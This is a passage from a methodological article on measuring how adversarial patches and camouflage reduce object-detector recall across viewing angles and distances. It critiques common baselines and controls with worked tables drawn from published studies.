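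Wide view bins can reintroduce the error on a smaller scale. Over all distances, the construction-site system recognised 88.6 percent of frames at 60 degrees and 77.1 percent at 75 degrees. If a bin covers 60 to 75 degrees, with most of its clean images taken near 60 and most of its patched images near 75, a patch with no effect could appear to lower recall by up to 11 or 12 points. Matched pairs avoid this because each patched image has a clean partner from the same position.

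### The cost of clean photographs

Clean photographs take less work than patched ones, but the usual objection to taking both is that it requires too much work. Yuan and Zhang argue that attaching each patch and photographing it from many views, for every scene and type of attack, is infeasible in a large study. That is a reasonable objection to photographing patches at scale, but their own method starts with clean photographs of each real scene from many positions.

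One set of clean images can serve every patch tested on the same object under the same conditions. With k patches, V views and n images per view, the tester needs k × V × n patched images and V × n clean ones. The clean images double the total number of images for one patch but add only 20 percent for five patches.

In *MVPatch*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) physically tested person-hiding patches by photographing volunteers holding six patches and one harmless picture, at angles from 0 to 90 degrees and distances from 1 to 4 metres. The harmless picture took up 1,194 of the 9,681 images, which added about 14 percent to the work of testing the patches. It is a control and not a true clean baseline, since it still covers part of the person, but clean images would have taken about as much effort. The harmless picture had an "attack success rate" of 5.03 percent, while the weakest patch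 had 8.32 percent. Without the control, a reader might have attributed all of the 8.32 percent to the patch.

Bagley and colleagues displayed patches on a screen instead of printing them. This makes repeat measurements even easier, because the tester can switch from a patch to a black screen without moving the camera or the cardboard figure. They did this at distances from 2 to 9 metres, sideways angles up to 45 degrees and vertical angles up to 20 degrees. The detector's scores for the cardboard people generally fell with distance even without a patch, so a baseline from 2 metres would have made the patches look stronger at 9 metres than they were.

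Clean photographs are difficult to take when a pattern, such as a full car wrap, is hard to remove. The tester can photograph the car before wrapping it, or use a second car of the same model and colour. With either option, light or position may change between the two sets of images, but these changes are usually easier to control than the difference between a front and a side view.

If the number of photographs is fixed, it is better to test fewer views and take both clean and patched images at each. With 400 photographs, a tester can measure the recall drop at ten views, using 20 clean and 20 patched images per view. Taking only patched images would cover twenty views at 20 images each but give no recall drop at any of them. Adding clean images at one view would give a usable drop only at that view.

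### Three uses of a reference view

Testers also use a reference view for purposes other than supplying a baseline, and these deserve separate treatment because some of them are sound.

When a designer optimises a patch for one camera position, it makes sense to measure how far other views are from that position and how quickly the effect fades. Yuan and Zhang optimised patches this way and found success concentrated near the chosen view. This view need not be the front or the view with the highest clean recall. In their driving scenes, the camera saw the road signs at an angle. Optimising a patch for one view does not show how well the detector finds clean objects at other views.

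A tester may also use the recall drop at a reference view as a yardstick for robustness to angle. The share of the effect that remains at another view is

share retained = recall drop at the other view / recall drop at the reference view

Suppose a patch lowers recall from 0.95 to 0.35 at the front and from 0.60 to 0.50 at the side. Measured against clean recall at the same view, the drops are 0.60 and 0.10, so the patch retains 17 percent of its frontal effect at the side. If the tester used the frontal clean recall for both views, the side drop would appear to be 0.45 and the patch would seem to retain 75 percent of its effect. A patch that works mainly from the front would then appear to work from many angles.

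Patches that create false objects need a baseline other than clean recall. Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AngleRoCL*, studied patches that make a detector report a stop sign where there is none, and judged success at other angles against success from the front. They generated 50 patches from each of 15 text descriptions, placed each patch digitally in a scene, and varied the sideways angle in one-degree steps. For most descriptions, the detector's confidence in the false sign rose towards the front. These scenes contain no real sign, so clean recall does not exist, and the baseline is the rate at which the detector reports a stop sign in the same scene without the patch. If that rate is close to zero at every angle, testers can compare success rates between angles directly. For a patch that hides a real object, the same comparison would mix the patch's effect with the detector's ordinary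 misses.

Only the remaining use, with the reference view's clean recall as the baseline for all the other views, causes errors.

### How a common baseline distorts the recall drop

The error can go in either direction. The table shows two separate tests, each with a reference view and one other view.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recall at the reference view | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Clean recall at the other view | 0.60 | 0.95 |
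| Patched recall at the other view | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Apparent drop, from the reference view | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| True drop, from the same view | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In the first test, the detector misses many objects in the side view even when they are clean. The patch removes 10 detections per 100 there, but measured against clean recall at the reference view, the loss appears to be 45. In the second test, clean recall is lower at the reference view than at the other view. The patch removes 30 detections per 100 at the other view, but the reference-view baseline gives a loss of only 5, so a reader would probably conclude that the patch does not work there.

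The size of the error follows from the arithmetic. Let C and P stand for clean and patched recall, with "ref" for the reference view and v for any other view:

C(ref) − P(v) = [C(v) − P(v)] + [C(ref) − C(v)]

The left side is the apparent drop. On the right, the first bracket is the true drop and the second is the difference in clean recall between the two views. The second bracket does not involve the patch, so it adds the same error for a strong patch, a weak patch or a blank sheet with no effect. In the first test it adds 0.35, so a patch with no effect would appear to remove 35 detections per 100. In the second test it subtracts 0.25, so the same patch would appear to improve detection.

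When the patched recall at every view is subtracted from the same clean recall, measured at a reference view, the view with the lowest patched recall always shows the largest apparent drop. A chart of these drops by angle therefore contains no more information about the differences between angles than patched recall alone, although it may look like a chart of the patch's effect.

Comparisons between patches at a single view are safer. If recall from the same position is 0.50 with one patch and 0.30 with another, the detector misses 20 more objects per 100 with the second patch, whichever baseline the tester uses. A paper with a reference-view baseline can therefore still support a claim that its patch outperforms another patch at 60 degrees, provided the conditions matched, but not that its patch works nearly as well at 60 degrees as at the front.

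### An example with five camera altitudes

*ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports both clean and attacked recall for several groups of camera positions, so we can apply both baselines to the same results. The attack alters a 3D Gaussian splatting model, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs that software can render from any position. After the alteration, a car looks normal from the ground but looks like grass from above.

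The researchers rendered the clean and altered car from five groups of cameras at different average heights above it, and averaged the recall of six detectors. In the table, the fourth column gives the true drop in recall and the fifth gives that drop as a share of clean recall. The last two columns show the apparent drops when every group is compared with clean recall at 20 metres, where it is highest, or at 12 metres, where it is lowest.

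| Altitude | Clean recall | Attacked recall | Same-view drop | Relative drop | Drop from 20 m baseline | Drop from 12 m baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0.214 | 0.031 | 0.183 | 86% | 0.409 | 0.183 |
| 16 m | 0.289 | 0.021 | 0.268 | 93% | 0.419 | 0.193 |
| 20 m | 0.440 | 0.196 | 0.244 | 55% | 0.244 | 0.018 |
| 24 m | 0.349 | 0.048 | 0.301 | 86% | 0.392 | 0.166 |
| 30 m | 0.363 | 0.156 | 0.207 | 57% | 0.284 | 0.058 |

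With same-view baselines, the drop in recall is smallest at 12 metres and largest at 24 metres. With the 20-metre baseline, the drop at 12 metres more than doubles and becomes the second largest, just behind 16 metres, and the drop at 24 metres ranks third. More than half of the apparent loss at 12 metres comes from the difference in clean recall between 20 metres (0.440) and 12 metres (0.214), not from the camouflage.

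The 12-metre baseline produces the opposite error because, in these renderings, the closest cameras had the lowest clean recall. At 20 metres, the camouflage reduced recall by 0.244, but the drop from the 12-metre baseline is only 0.018. Someone who used the closest cameras as the reference, expecting closer objects to be easier to detect, would have concluded that the attack hardly works at 20 metres.

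The relative drops give yet another order. The attack removed 86 percent of the clean detections at 12 metres and 55 percent at 20 metres, although the drop in recall was larger at 20 metres. The detectors found few clean cars from 12 metres and twice as many from 20 metres, so the camouflage hid more cars at 20 metres even though it hid a smaller share of them.

Hull and colleagues conclude that the attack works at every altitude they tested, and the same-view drops support this. The example is limited as evidence about patches because the attack changes a digital model, and the researchers leave its transfer to printed objects for later work. Altitude is also an imperfect substitute for angle. Each group of cameras covers part of a hemisphere, so it mixes several angles, and changing the altitude changes the distance too. The table does not give the number of images per altitude, so some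 of the smaller differences between rows could be due to chance. These limits do not affect the comparison of baselines, because it applies different subtractions to the same recalls.

### Views with low clean recall

A same-view baseline removes the error from comparing different views, but some views are still less informative than others. A recall drop cannot exceed clean recall, so a view with low clean recall can show only a small drop. This is called a floor effect. In the altitude example, clean recall at 12 metres was 0.214, so no attack could have caused a larger drop there. The camouflage caused a drop of 0.183 at 12 metres and 0.301 at 24 metres. The smaller drop at 12 metres is therefore weak evidence that the camouflage itself works less well there.

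The floor also affects comparisons between detectors. In the same study's main test of the grass camouflage, recall fell from 0.797 to 0.481 for YOLOv3 and from 0.316 to 0.013 for YOLOv8. These drops are nearly equal, at 0.316 and 0.303, but the conditional success rates were very different. Of the views where each detector had found the car before, YOLOv3 lost it in 43 percent (54 of 126) and YOLOv8 in 98 percent (49 of 50). The recall drops alone would make the two detectors look equally vulnerable.

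A test also stops distinguishing good patches from better ones when recall is near zero. If clean recall is 0.20 and one patch reduces it to 0.02, a stronger patch can lower it by at most another 0.02. The tester could raise clean recall by moving the camera closer or lowering the confidence threshold, but that would test a different view or detector setting. It is better to keep the difficult view in the results, report its clean recall, and not use it to rank patches.

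Dividing by clean recall avoids the ceiling on the drop, but the ratio becomes unstable when clean recall is low, because one or two images can change it greatly. The table shows how the ratio changes at two views if the detector finds one more or one fewer clean object, with the patched results unchanged. Each view has 20 clean and 20 patched images.

| | Easy view: 9 of 20 found when patched | Hard view: 1 of 20 found when patched |
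|---|---|---|
| One fewer clean detection | 17 found, relative drop 47% | 1 found, relative drop 0% |
| Observed result | 18 found, relative drop 50% | 2 found, relative drop 50% |
| One more clean detection | 19 found, relative drop 53% | 3 found, relative drop 67% |

The relative drop in recall is 1 − P/C, where P is patched recall and C is clean recall. It is 50 percent at both views, but at the hard view one fewer clean detection would have made it 0 percent, and one more would have made it 67 percent. The absolute drop, C − P, changes by only 5 percentage points per image at either view. A small change in C alters the relative drop by about P/C² times that change. This multiplier is 0.45/0.90², or 0.56, for the easy view and 0.05/0.10², or 5, for the hard view, so the same small error in clean recall has about nine times the effect at the hard view. If the detector finds no clean objects,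 the relative drop is undefined.

A tester can set a minimum clean recall before the test and report no relative drop for views below it. The choice of minimum is a matter of judgement. The counts should be reported in any case, so that readers can see how many detections each percentage covers. The results should still include views with low clean recall, so that readers know the detector fails there even without a patch.

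### A lucky or hand-picked reference

Even if clean recall is the same at every view, which would make a reference-view baseline fair in principle, the tester still has to estimate it from a limited number of images. A chance error in the reference-view estimate then affects every comparison.

For example, suppose true clean recall is 0.80 at all views and the tester takes ten clean images at the front. The detector will find all ten objects about one time in nine (0.80¹⁰ = 0.107), which gives a reference recall of 1.00. A patch with no effect would then show an average drop of about 20 points at every other view. The results at eight views would seem to support each other, although they all contain the same error from the reference recall. If the tester took separate clean images at each view, some drops would be too high and others too low, and the errors would partly cancel in an average.

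If the tester takes ten clean images at the front and ten patched images at each of eight other views, the typical chance error in the average drop in recall is about 13 percentage points. If the tester also takes ten clean images at each of the eight views and uses those as baselines, the error falls to about 6 points. Most of the improvement comes from having 80 clean images instead of ten, and taking all 80 at the front would reduce the error just as much. But a front baseline assumes that clean recall is the same at the other views, and images taken only at the front can't test that.

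Choosing the reference view after seeing the results makes the problem worse. A tester who wants a view where the detector clearly works may pick the one with the highest clean recall. If the views really differ, the reference is then at least as good as every other view, so the difference in clean recall can only inflate the apparent drops. The 20-metre baseline in the altitude example inflated the drops in all four other rows.

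Using the view with the highest measured clean recall as the reference introduces a bias even if the views do not differ. Suppose the tester takes ten clean images at each of nine views, and true clean recall is 0.80 at all of them. There is a 64 percent probability that, by chance, the detector finds all ten objects in at least one view. The highest of the nine measured recalls will be about 0.96 on average. If the tester uses that value as the baseline for every view, a patch with no effect will show an average drop of about 16 points.

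Real differences between views can be just as small. Over all distances, the construction-site system recognised 33 of 35 frames at 15 degrees, its best view, and 32 of 35 at both 0 and 30 degrees. Because the gap is only one frame, another set of seven sites might well have produced a different best view.

The same bias arises when a tester uses the view with the largest recall drop as the reference and measures how much of that drop remains at other views. The largest observed drop is probably due partly to luck, so this comparison will tend to overstate how quickly the patch weakens with angle. In both cases, the tester can avoid the bias by choosing the reference before collecting results, for instance the front view or the view for which the designer optimised the patch. A tester who wants to select the best view from data should use one set of images to identify it and a fresh set to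 measure it. This removes the bias, but clean recall at the reference view still cannot substitute for clean recall at other views.

### Comparing the patch's effect at two views

Once each view has its own recall drop, the tester can ask whether the patch does more harm at one view than at another. The direct measure is the difference between the two drops:

difference between drops = [C(A) − P(A)] − [C(B) − P(B)]

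Suppose the two non-reference views from the earlier examples belong to one test. View A has a clean recall of 0.95 and a patched recall of 0.65, and view B has a clean recall of 0.60 and a patched recall of 0.50. The patch lowers recall by 0.30 at view A and by 0.10 at view B. The difference is 0.20, so the patch removes 20 more detections per 100 object instances at view A than at view B.

Judged by patched recall alone, the patch appears to work better at view B, where the detector finds 50 percent of patched objects, than at view A, where it finds 65 percent. Subtracting patched recall from a common baseline gives the same wrong ranking whatever the baseline's value, because the baseline cancels out when the two views are compared and leaves only the difference in patched recall.

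Showing that a patch's effect differs between two views requires testing the difference between the drops in recall. A common shortcut is to test each view separately and report a significant effect at one but not the other, which is not enough. Suppose the drop is 30 points at the front and 10 points at the side, each give or take 20. Only the front drop is significant, because the range for the side drop includes zero. But the difference between the drops is 20 points, give or take about 28 if the two sets of images are independent, so it could easily be zero. Estimating this difference as precisely as a single drop takes more images, because it combines the uncertainty of four recalls instead of two.

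The answer can also depend on whether the tester compares recall drops or relative drops. In the altitude example, the recall drop was 0.061 larger at 20 metres than at 12 metres, but the relative drop was 31 points smaller. The tester should choose one as the main measure before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to report whichever makes the patch look better.

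## Blank and random patches as controls

Comparing clean and patched recall at the same view measures the effect of attaching a patch to an object, but not how much of that effect comes from the pattern, because even a plain sheet of paper hides part of the object and adds new edges and colours. To isolate the pattern's effect, testers compare recall with the optimised patch to recall with a control patch, which has a blank or random pattern and is the same size and in the same position.

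### Splitting the recall drop

Let C, K and P stand for clean, control and patched recall at one view. Then

C − P = (C − K) + (K − P)

The left side is the total drop. On the right, C − K is the effect of attaching any covering of that size, and K − P is the further drop caused by the optimised pattern. The table gives an invented example with two views.

| | Front | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recall | 0.95 | 0.80 |
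| Control recall | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Patched recall | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total drop | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Effect of covering | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Effect of the pattern | 0.50 | 0.05 |

From the side, a blank sheet would cause most of the recall loss, and the pattern keeps only a tenth of its frontal effect. Without the control, the patch would seem half as effective from the side as from the front. The control therefore needs its own images at every view, as the clean baseline does, and one set can serve all patches of the same size and position.

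The total drop in recall matters most to anyone who relies on the detector. A driverless car that misses a stop sign is equally dangerous whether an optimised pattern or a blank square hid the sign. Separating the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the sign can still help in choosing a remedy. Software that recognises adversarial patterns may do nothing about a blank square, while training the detector on partly hidden signs might help with both.

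A claim that an optimisation method works depends on K − P, the recall with a control patch minus the recall with the optimised patch. If that difference is close to zero, the loss of detections is real, but an unoptimised patch, such as a blank piece of cardboard, causes about the same loss.

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, an early study of patches that hide people, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) used a patch of random noise as a control. They pasted this patch and three optimised patches onto photographs of pedestrians and measured the recall of the detector YOLOv2. The three optimised patches differed in which of the detector's scores they were meant to lower. Clean recall was 100 percent because the labels came from the detector's own predictions.

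| Score that the patch was meant to lower | Patched recall | Total drop | Drop with random noise | Added by the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any object | 26.46% | 73.54 | 12.86 | 60.68 |
| Product of both probabilities | 39.31% | 60.69 | 12.86 | 47.83 |
| Probability of a person | 77.58% | 22.42 | 12.86 | 9.56 |

Noise explains about a sixth of the drop for the strongest patch, so most of that drop must come from the pattern, but it explains more than half for the weakest. Reporting only the weakest patch's fall from 100 to 77.58 percent would therefore overstate the pattern's effect by more than a factor of two.

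### White and black squares on a stop sign

D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed physical comparison with plain coverings in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*. They ran the detector YOLOv5n on board a Quanser QCar, a small research vehicle with a front camera. Their three optimised patches were "naturalistic", meaning that an image generator made them look like ordinary pictures. The searches started from images of a peacock, a dog and a bear.

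The team printed the patches and mounted them on a stop sign, and used plain white and black squares as controls. They tested the five coverings in three sizes (small, medium and large), at three positions on the sign and at five distances from the camera (0.30 to 0.90 metres), which makes 225 combinations. For each combination, they kept the car and sign still for 15 seconds and recorded, for every frame, the detector's confidence that the sign was a stop sign. The table shows the change from clean confidence for the large coverings, averaged over all three positions.

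| Distance | Clean confidence | White | Black | Peacock | Dog | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.779 | −0.270 | −0.232 | −0.359 | −0.323 | −0.358 |
| 0.38 m | 0.711 | −0.243 | −0.264 | −0.293 | −0.307 | −0.301 |
| 0.45 m | 0.851 | −0.132 | −0.079 | −0.035 | −0.147 | −0.142 |
| 0.60 m | 0.786 | −0.060 | −0.146 | −0.092 | −0.041 | −0.106 |
| 0.90 m | 0.899 | −0.088 | −0.019 | −0.013 | −0.010 | −0.004 |

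At 0.30 metres, all three patches lowered confidence more than either square did, but the squares produced roughly 70 percent of the patches' average effect. At 0.60 metres, the black square lowered confidence by 0.146, more than any of the patches, and at 0.90 metres the white square lowered it the most. These results give no evidence that the large patterns had any effect beyond that of plain covering at 0.60 metres or farther.

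The results for the three sizes at 0.30 metres are more favourable to the patterns. In the next table, the middle columns show the averages for the two squares and for the three patches, and the last column shows the difference.

| Size | Share of the image covered | Squares | Patches | Added by the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6.3% | +0.012 | −0.176 | −0.188 |
| Medium | 10.7% | −0.198 | −0.303 | −0.105 |
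| Large | 14.2% | −0.251 | −0.347 | −0.096 |

D'Urso and colleagues point out that larger patches lowered confidence more at this distance. The controls suggest that the extra loss came from covering more of the sign. The pattern itself added most at the small size, where plain squares had almost no effect. This may be partly because a large plain square had already removed much of the confidence that a pattern could take away. The small patches are still the best evidence in the study that the optimisation worked, even though they caused the smallest total drops in confidence.

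Small differences in these tables mean little, because clean confidence varied between 0.71 and 0.90 with no steady trend over distance. At 0.60 metres, all five small coverings appeared to raise confidence slightly. A 15-second recording of a motionless scene contains many frames but only one mounting of the patch, so averaging over frames does not remove the effect of its exact placement.

The study measured confidence rather than recall, and the scores varied across frames and positions, so the actual recall is unknown. With the large coverings at 0.30 metres, average confidence was about 0.43 with a patch and 0.53 with a square. If every score had equalled its average, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would always have missed the patched sign and always found the sign with a square. At 0.60 metres every average was at least 0.64, so under the same assumption that detector would have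 missed nothing.

The team varied distance but not viewing angle, so the results do not show whether a control's effect changes as the camera moves sideways. They conclude that physical tests need plain coverings as baselines because a measured drop "may reflect sign occlusion rather than attack structure", and this reasoning applies at any angle.

### Random patches across detectors

The effect of plain covering also differs between detectors. This complicates claims that a patch "transfers", meaning it works on detectors other than the one it was optimised against. Bagley and colleagues applied a random patch and several optimised ones to eight detectors in a digital test on photographs of pedestrians. The table shows the fall in average precision (AP) on five of the detectors for the random patch and for AdvPatch, an older patch optimised against YOLOv2 with the method of Thys and colleagues.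 Clean AP was 100 percent throughout.

| Detector | Drop with random patch | Drop with AdvPatch | Random as a share of AdvPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 7.77 | 75.03 | 10% |
| YOLOv5m | 3.31 | 25.86 | 13% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.46 | 27.45 | 20% |
| DETR | 22.32 | 48.78 | 46% |
| YOLOv5x | 11.60 | 19.35 | 60% |

On YOLOv2, the random patch left AP at 92.23 percent, and nearly all of the optimised patch's effect came from its pattern. On DETR, the random patch lowered AP to 77.68 percent and AdvPatch lowered it to 51.22 percent, so the pattern accounts for only about 26 of the 49 points lost to AdvPatch. Without the random-patch result, a reader would overestimate how well AdvPatch transfers to DETR. Each detector therefore needs its own control.

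The share of a patch's effect that a random pattern reproduces can also depend on the measure. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) pasted patches onto car roofs in aerial images. AP, their measure of detection performance, was 56.22 percent on clean images, 20.01 percent with a random pattern and 5.98 percent with one of their optimised patterns. The random pattern alone therefore produced 72 percent of the total drop, yet Woo and Lee write that the drop is "mainly caused by the optimized adversarial patterns". Their confidence results fit that claim better, since the random pattern lowered the detector's confidence that an object was present by 29 percent on average, and the optimised one by 73 percent.

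Woo and Lee also tested strips laid on the ground around each car. Random strips lowered AP to 27.28 percent, even though they did not cover the car. C − K can therefore include more than the effect of hiding parts of an object, since new shapes beside it may also disrupt detection or cause false boxes.

The physical results that Woo and Lee present come from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Du and colleagues used random patterns in their digital test but printed and filmed only optimised patches. In the digital test of a car park, the random pattern lowered the detector's object score by 51 percent on average. When they filmed a white car with a printed patch in the same car park, the score fell by only 25 percent. Without a printed control, nobody can tell whether the optimised pattern contributed to that fall. Du and colleagues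 cite the burden of physical experiments, including approval for drone flights, as a reason for not testing every combination. But they filmed their other scene from a tall building, where a random poster would have been fairly easy to add.

An adversarial patch can beat a control much more easily when success requires one particular wrong label. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) describes a patch designed to make a detector assign a chosen class to an object. When printed and placed on the bonnets of two toy cars, the patch had a success rate of 95.9 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for a random patch of the same size and shape. Covering part of a car can easily make a detector miss it, but will rarely make the detector report one specific other object. The control therefore rules out chance as an explanation for the relabelling, but does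 not measure how many detections would be lost from the covering alone.

### A screen on cardboard figures

Bagley and colleagues used two controls, a black screen and random noise, in their physical test with a screen on cardboard cut-outs. They tested cut-outs of six celebrities and characters over a range of distances and angles in a laboratory with controlled lighting.

This arrangement comes closer than most physical tests to measuring the pattern's effect at each view, although it measures scores rather than recall. The researchers expected patches to work best from straight ahead and to weaken steadily towards the sides. The results only roughly matched this expectation, and some patches still lowered the scores at extreme angles. The effect of the optimised patches generally shrank with distance, but there were large spikes that the researchers could not fully explain. They also tested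 the patches physically on detectors other than YOLOv2, but wrote that those results "were not good enough to be reported". Publishing them would have been useful, because the digital test had suggested that the patches transferred to several of these detectors.

The paper describes the black screen and random noise as its baselines, but both still hide part of the figure. If the "clean" results in its charts come from the black screen, the test measures the drop in recall from black screen to patch (K − P) well, but it can't measure the total drop from bare figure to patch. Measuring the total drop requires removing the screen and photographing the figure from the same positions.

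A screen can also give different results from print because it emits light, while paper only reflects it. In physical tests with a printed patch, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that the attack weakened as the lighting became stronger. A screen set to a fixed brightness would probably respond differently, since it looks dimmer beside its surroundings in strong light. Its colours may also shift when the camera moves to the side, and its glass can reflect lamps or windows.

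Screens can show colours that printers cannot, so a pattern that relies on vivid colours may do better on a screen than on paper. Designers of printed patches often penalise colours that cannot be printed during optimisation, but Bagley and colleagues dropped this penalty because they did not need to print.

Much of the screen's effect applies to the control and the patch alike, so comparing them on that screen is still sound. How far the result applies to paper or cloth is uncertain. A tester can check by printing one optimised patch and one control and repeating the measurement at a few of the views. If the difference in recall between control and patch (K − P) is similar on screen and in print, the remaining measurements can be made on the screen.

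### Choosing a fair control

The effect of covering the object and the effect of the patch's pattern add up exactly to the total effect, but the size of each depends on the control. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) compared several controls on the same photographs of people. The table shows AP for two detectors, with a patch optimised against YOLOv2 in the last row.

| Covering | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
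|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 82.2 |
| Random noise | 52.0 | 59.8 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| Part of a Seurat painting | 43.4 | 51.6 |
| Optimised patch | 10.7 | 21.5 |

On Faster R-CNN, a random noise patch alone causes 37 percent of the total drop, and a plain grey patch alone causes 53 percent. The adversarial pattern therefore seems to cause most of the drop when noise is the control, but slightly less than half when grey is. The painting, which the researchers chose because it looked similar to their patch, was the most harmful control on YOLOv2 but not on Faster R-CNN.

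Brightness and colour are one reason for such differences. In the stop-sign study, the large black square lowered confidence more than twice as much as the white one at 0.60 metres, but at 0.90 metres the white one lowered it more. If white had been the only control at 0.60 metres, two of the three patches would have appeared to work. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* reduces the dependence on one shade by averaging over 11 levels of grey. It reports the effect of its patches as K − P, the further fall in AP below that average. It lists clean AP separately (0.59 for the original detector, against 0.52 with grey), so readers can calculate the total drop.

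A control can also match the patch's colours more closely. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tests patterns made of coloured cells, and its control randomly arranges cells from the same palette. The comparison isolates the effect of optimising the arrangement.

Fine random noise is a weaker control at a distance because its cells blur together. If a patch of 400 by 400 random cells is only 100 pixels wide in the image, each pixel averages about 16 cells, and the contrast between pixels falls to roughly a quarter of the contrast between cells. The noise then appears almost plain grey, while the larger shapes of an optimised patch remain visible. Random blocks about as coarse as those shapes make a better control.

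In a physical test, Wu and colleagues photographed people holding printed posters at 15 locations and used their main patch turned upside down as one of the controls. It had the same area, colours, paper and ink as the upright patch but performed poorly, which suggested that the detector was responding to something specific in the upright pattern. They also used a white poster and the Seurat painting, and took photographs without any poster, so the test included every condition needed for the full split. An upside-down control suits only patches optimised for one orientation. If the designer rotated the pattern through all angles during the search, it may work just as well upside down.

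The control must cover the same part of the object as the adversarial patch, as well as the same amount of area. In the Voronoi study, random patterns harmed detection much less in images where people wore them as part of their clothing than in photographs where they were pasted over people. The paper suggests that the pasted patches may have hidden the edges of the body, which the worn patterns left visible. This explanation is uncertain because the two tests also used different image collections. In a physical test, marks on the object can help the tester mount the patch and its controls in the same place.

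Material and gloss matter most when the test varies the viewing angle. From some positions, a glossy sheet can reflect a lamp or the sky towards the camera, and the glare hides the pattern. If the patch is glossy and the control is matte, the difference between them at those views is partly due to the paper. It is best to print both on the same stock with the same printer, including the blank control, because ink can change the finish. Reports should also name the material. *APRICOT*, for example, states that its patches were printed on a photo printer with the matte paper setting.

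Even a well-matched control is of little use if the light or camera position changes between photographs. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) note that viewing angle and shadow differ in physical comparisons of attacks, and they provide a simulated benchmark with clean, random-noise and adversarial images from identical views. But their attack success rate is one minus the ratio of the attacked score to the clean score, so it includes the effect of covering the object. Dividing by the random-noise score instead would measure the effect of the pattern.

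No single control is right for every test, so a reasonable minimum is a blank patch close to the optimised patch's average brightness and a random patch with similar colours and coarseness, both chosen before the results are known. If the optimised patch lowers recall more than one control but not the other, the evidence for the method is weak. Reporting recall for each control separately is better than reporting only the difference from whichever control makes the effect look larger.

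### Discarding images where a plain mask does the same

Some researchers use a control to select images instead of reporting its result. The supplement to *AntiStyler*, a defence that finds and masks adversarial patches, compares the detector's predictions on each patched image with its predictions when a black mask covers the patch. It excludes images in which the patch had no adversarial effect beyond hiding part of the object.

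When testing a defence, it makes sense to exclude images in which the object is undetectable because something covers its most important part. Masking the patch cannot bring the object back, so these images are of little use for measuring how well the defence works. But results on the remaining images overstate the strength of the patch, because the researchers kept only images in which the patch had an effect.

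For example, suppose a detector finds the car in each of 100 clean photographs. A black mask hides 30 of the cars, and the patch hides those 30 and 20 more, so the pattern adds 20 percentage points to the share of cars hidden. If the tester discards the 80 photographs in which the mask and the patch gave the same result, the patch succeeds in all 20 that remain, and its success rate is 100 percent even though the pattern hid only 20 of the 100 cars beyond those the mask hid.

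Keeping only the photographs in which the patch did more harm than the mask can make a useless pattern look perfect. Suppose the detector misses 30 cars with the patch and 30 with the mask, but chance differences between the images cause it to miss five cars only with the patch and five others only with the mask. The filter keeps only the photographs of the first five, so the patch appears to work every time.

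The conditional rate used by Liang and colleagues selects images using only the result with a grey square, so failures of the patch stay in the count. A tester who filters images should state how many were removed and report clean, control and patched recall for the full set.

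## Choosing viewing angles and combining their results

A recall drop at one view measures the patch's effect only from that camera position. To measure it more fully, a tester has to choose which views to photograph and how to combine their results. Either choice can change the overall recall drop by tens of points, even with the same patch, object and detector.

### Foreshortening, distance and curved surfaces

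A flat patch narrows in the image with the cosine of the azimuth, an effect called foreshortening.

| Azimuth | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 85° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of frontal width | 100% | 97% | 87% | 71% | 50% | 26% | 9% |

Moving the camera from the front to 30° reduces the patch's apparent width by 13 percent, while moving it from 60° to 90° removes the remaining half of the frontal width. The effects of azimuth and elevation multiply, so at 45° of each, an upright patch appears at half its frontal area (0.71 × 0.71). A patch lying flat on a car's roof, by contrast, appears larger as the camera rises.

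When the camera is twice as far away, the patch covers a quarter as many pixels in the image, but the object is also harder to detect. Detection of a patched object can therefore rise or fall with distance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, average precision (AP) with a printed patch rose from 60 to 85 percent as the distance increased to 9 metres, which suggests that the patch weakened faster than the detector did. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested a model car covered in a printed pattern. AP instead fell with distance, probably because the detector itself did worse at longer range.

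The object's outline also changes with angle. Suppose a car is 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, with a patch one metre wide on its back. From directly behind, the patch spans 56 percent of the car's width in the image. From 60° to the side, the patch appears half as wide, but the car's long side is now visible, so the patch spans only 10 percent.

In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues showed patches on screens attached to parked cars and filmed them from four metres away while moving the camera around. The attack usually worked when most of the car's back was visible, but almost always failed at wider angles, where the sides came into view. In another test, adding a second screen on the car's left side raised the best success rate from 43 to 74 percent of video frames.

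Curved surfaces distort a pattern unevenly. Suppose a pattern wraps around the front quarter of an upright cylinder, roughly like a print on a shirt. From 60° to the side, the far sixth of the pattern is hidden, while the near edge faces the camera almost directly. A flat patch at the same angle would stay fully visible but appear half as wide.

An object can also hide its own patch. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of patterned clothing, used simulated cameras at vertical angles from 0° in front of a person, through 90° overhead, to 180° behind. It reports that the attack succeeded in nearly every image between 0° and 60°, but in only about 57 percent between 80° and 90°. The paper attributes the drop to foreshortening and to the head and upper body blocking the camera's view of the torso, where the most disruptive part of the pattern is. Some rival patterns that also covered the shoulders still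 succeeded in more than 75 percent of images between 80° and 90°.

### What moves when the angle changes

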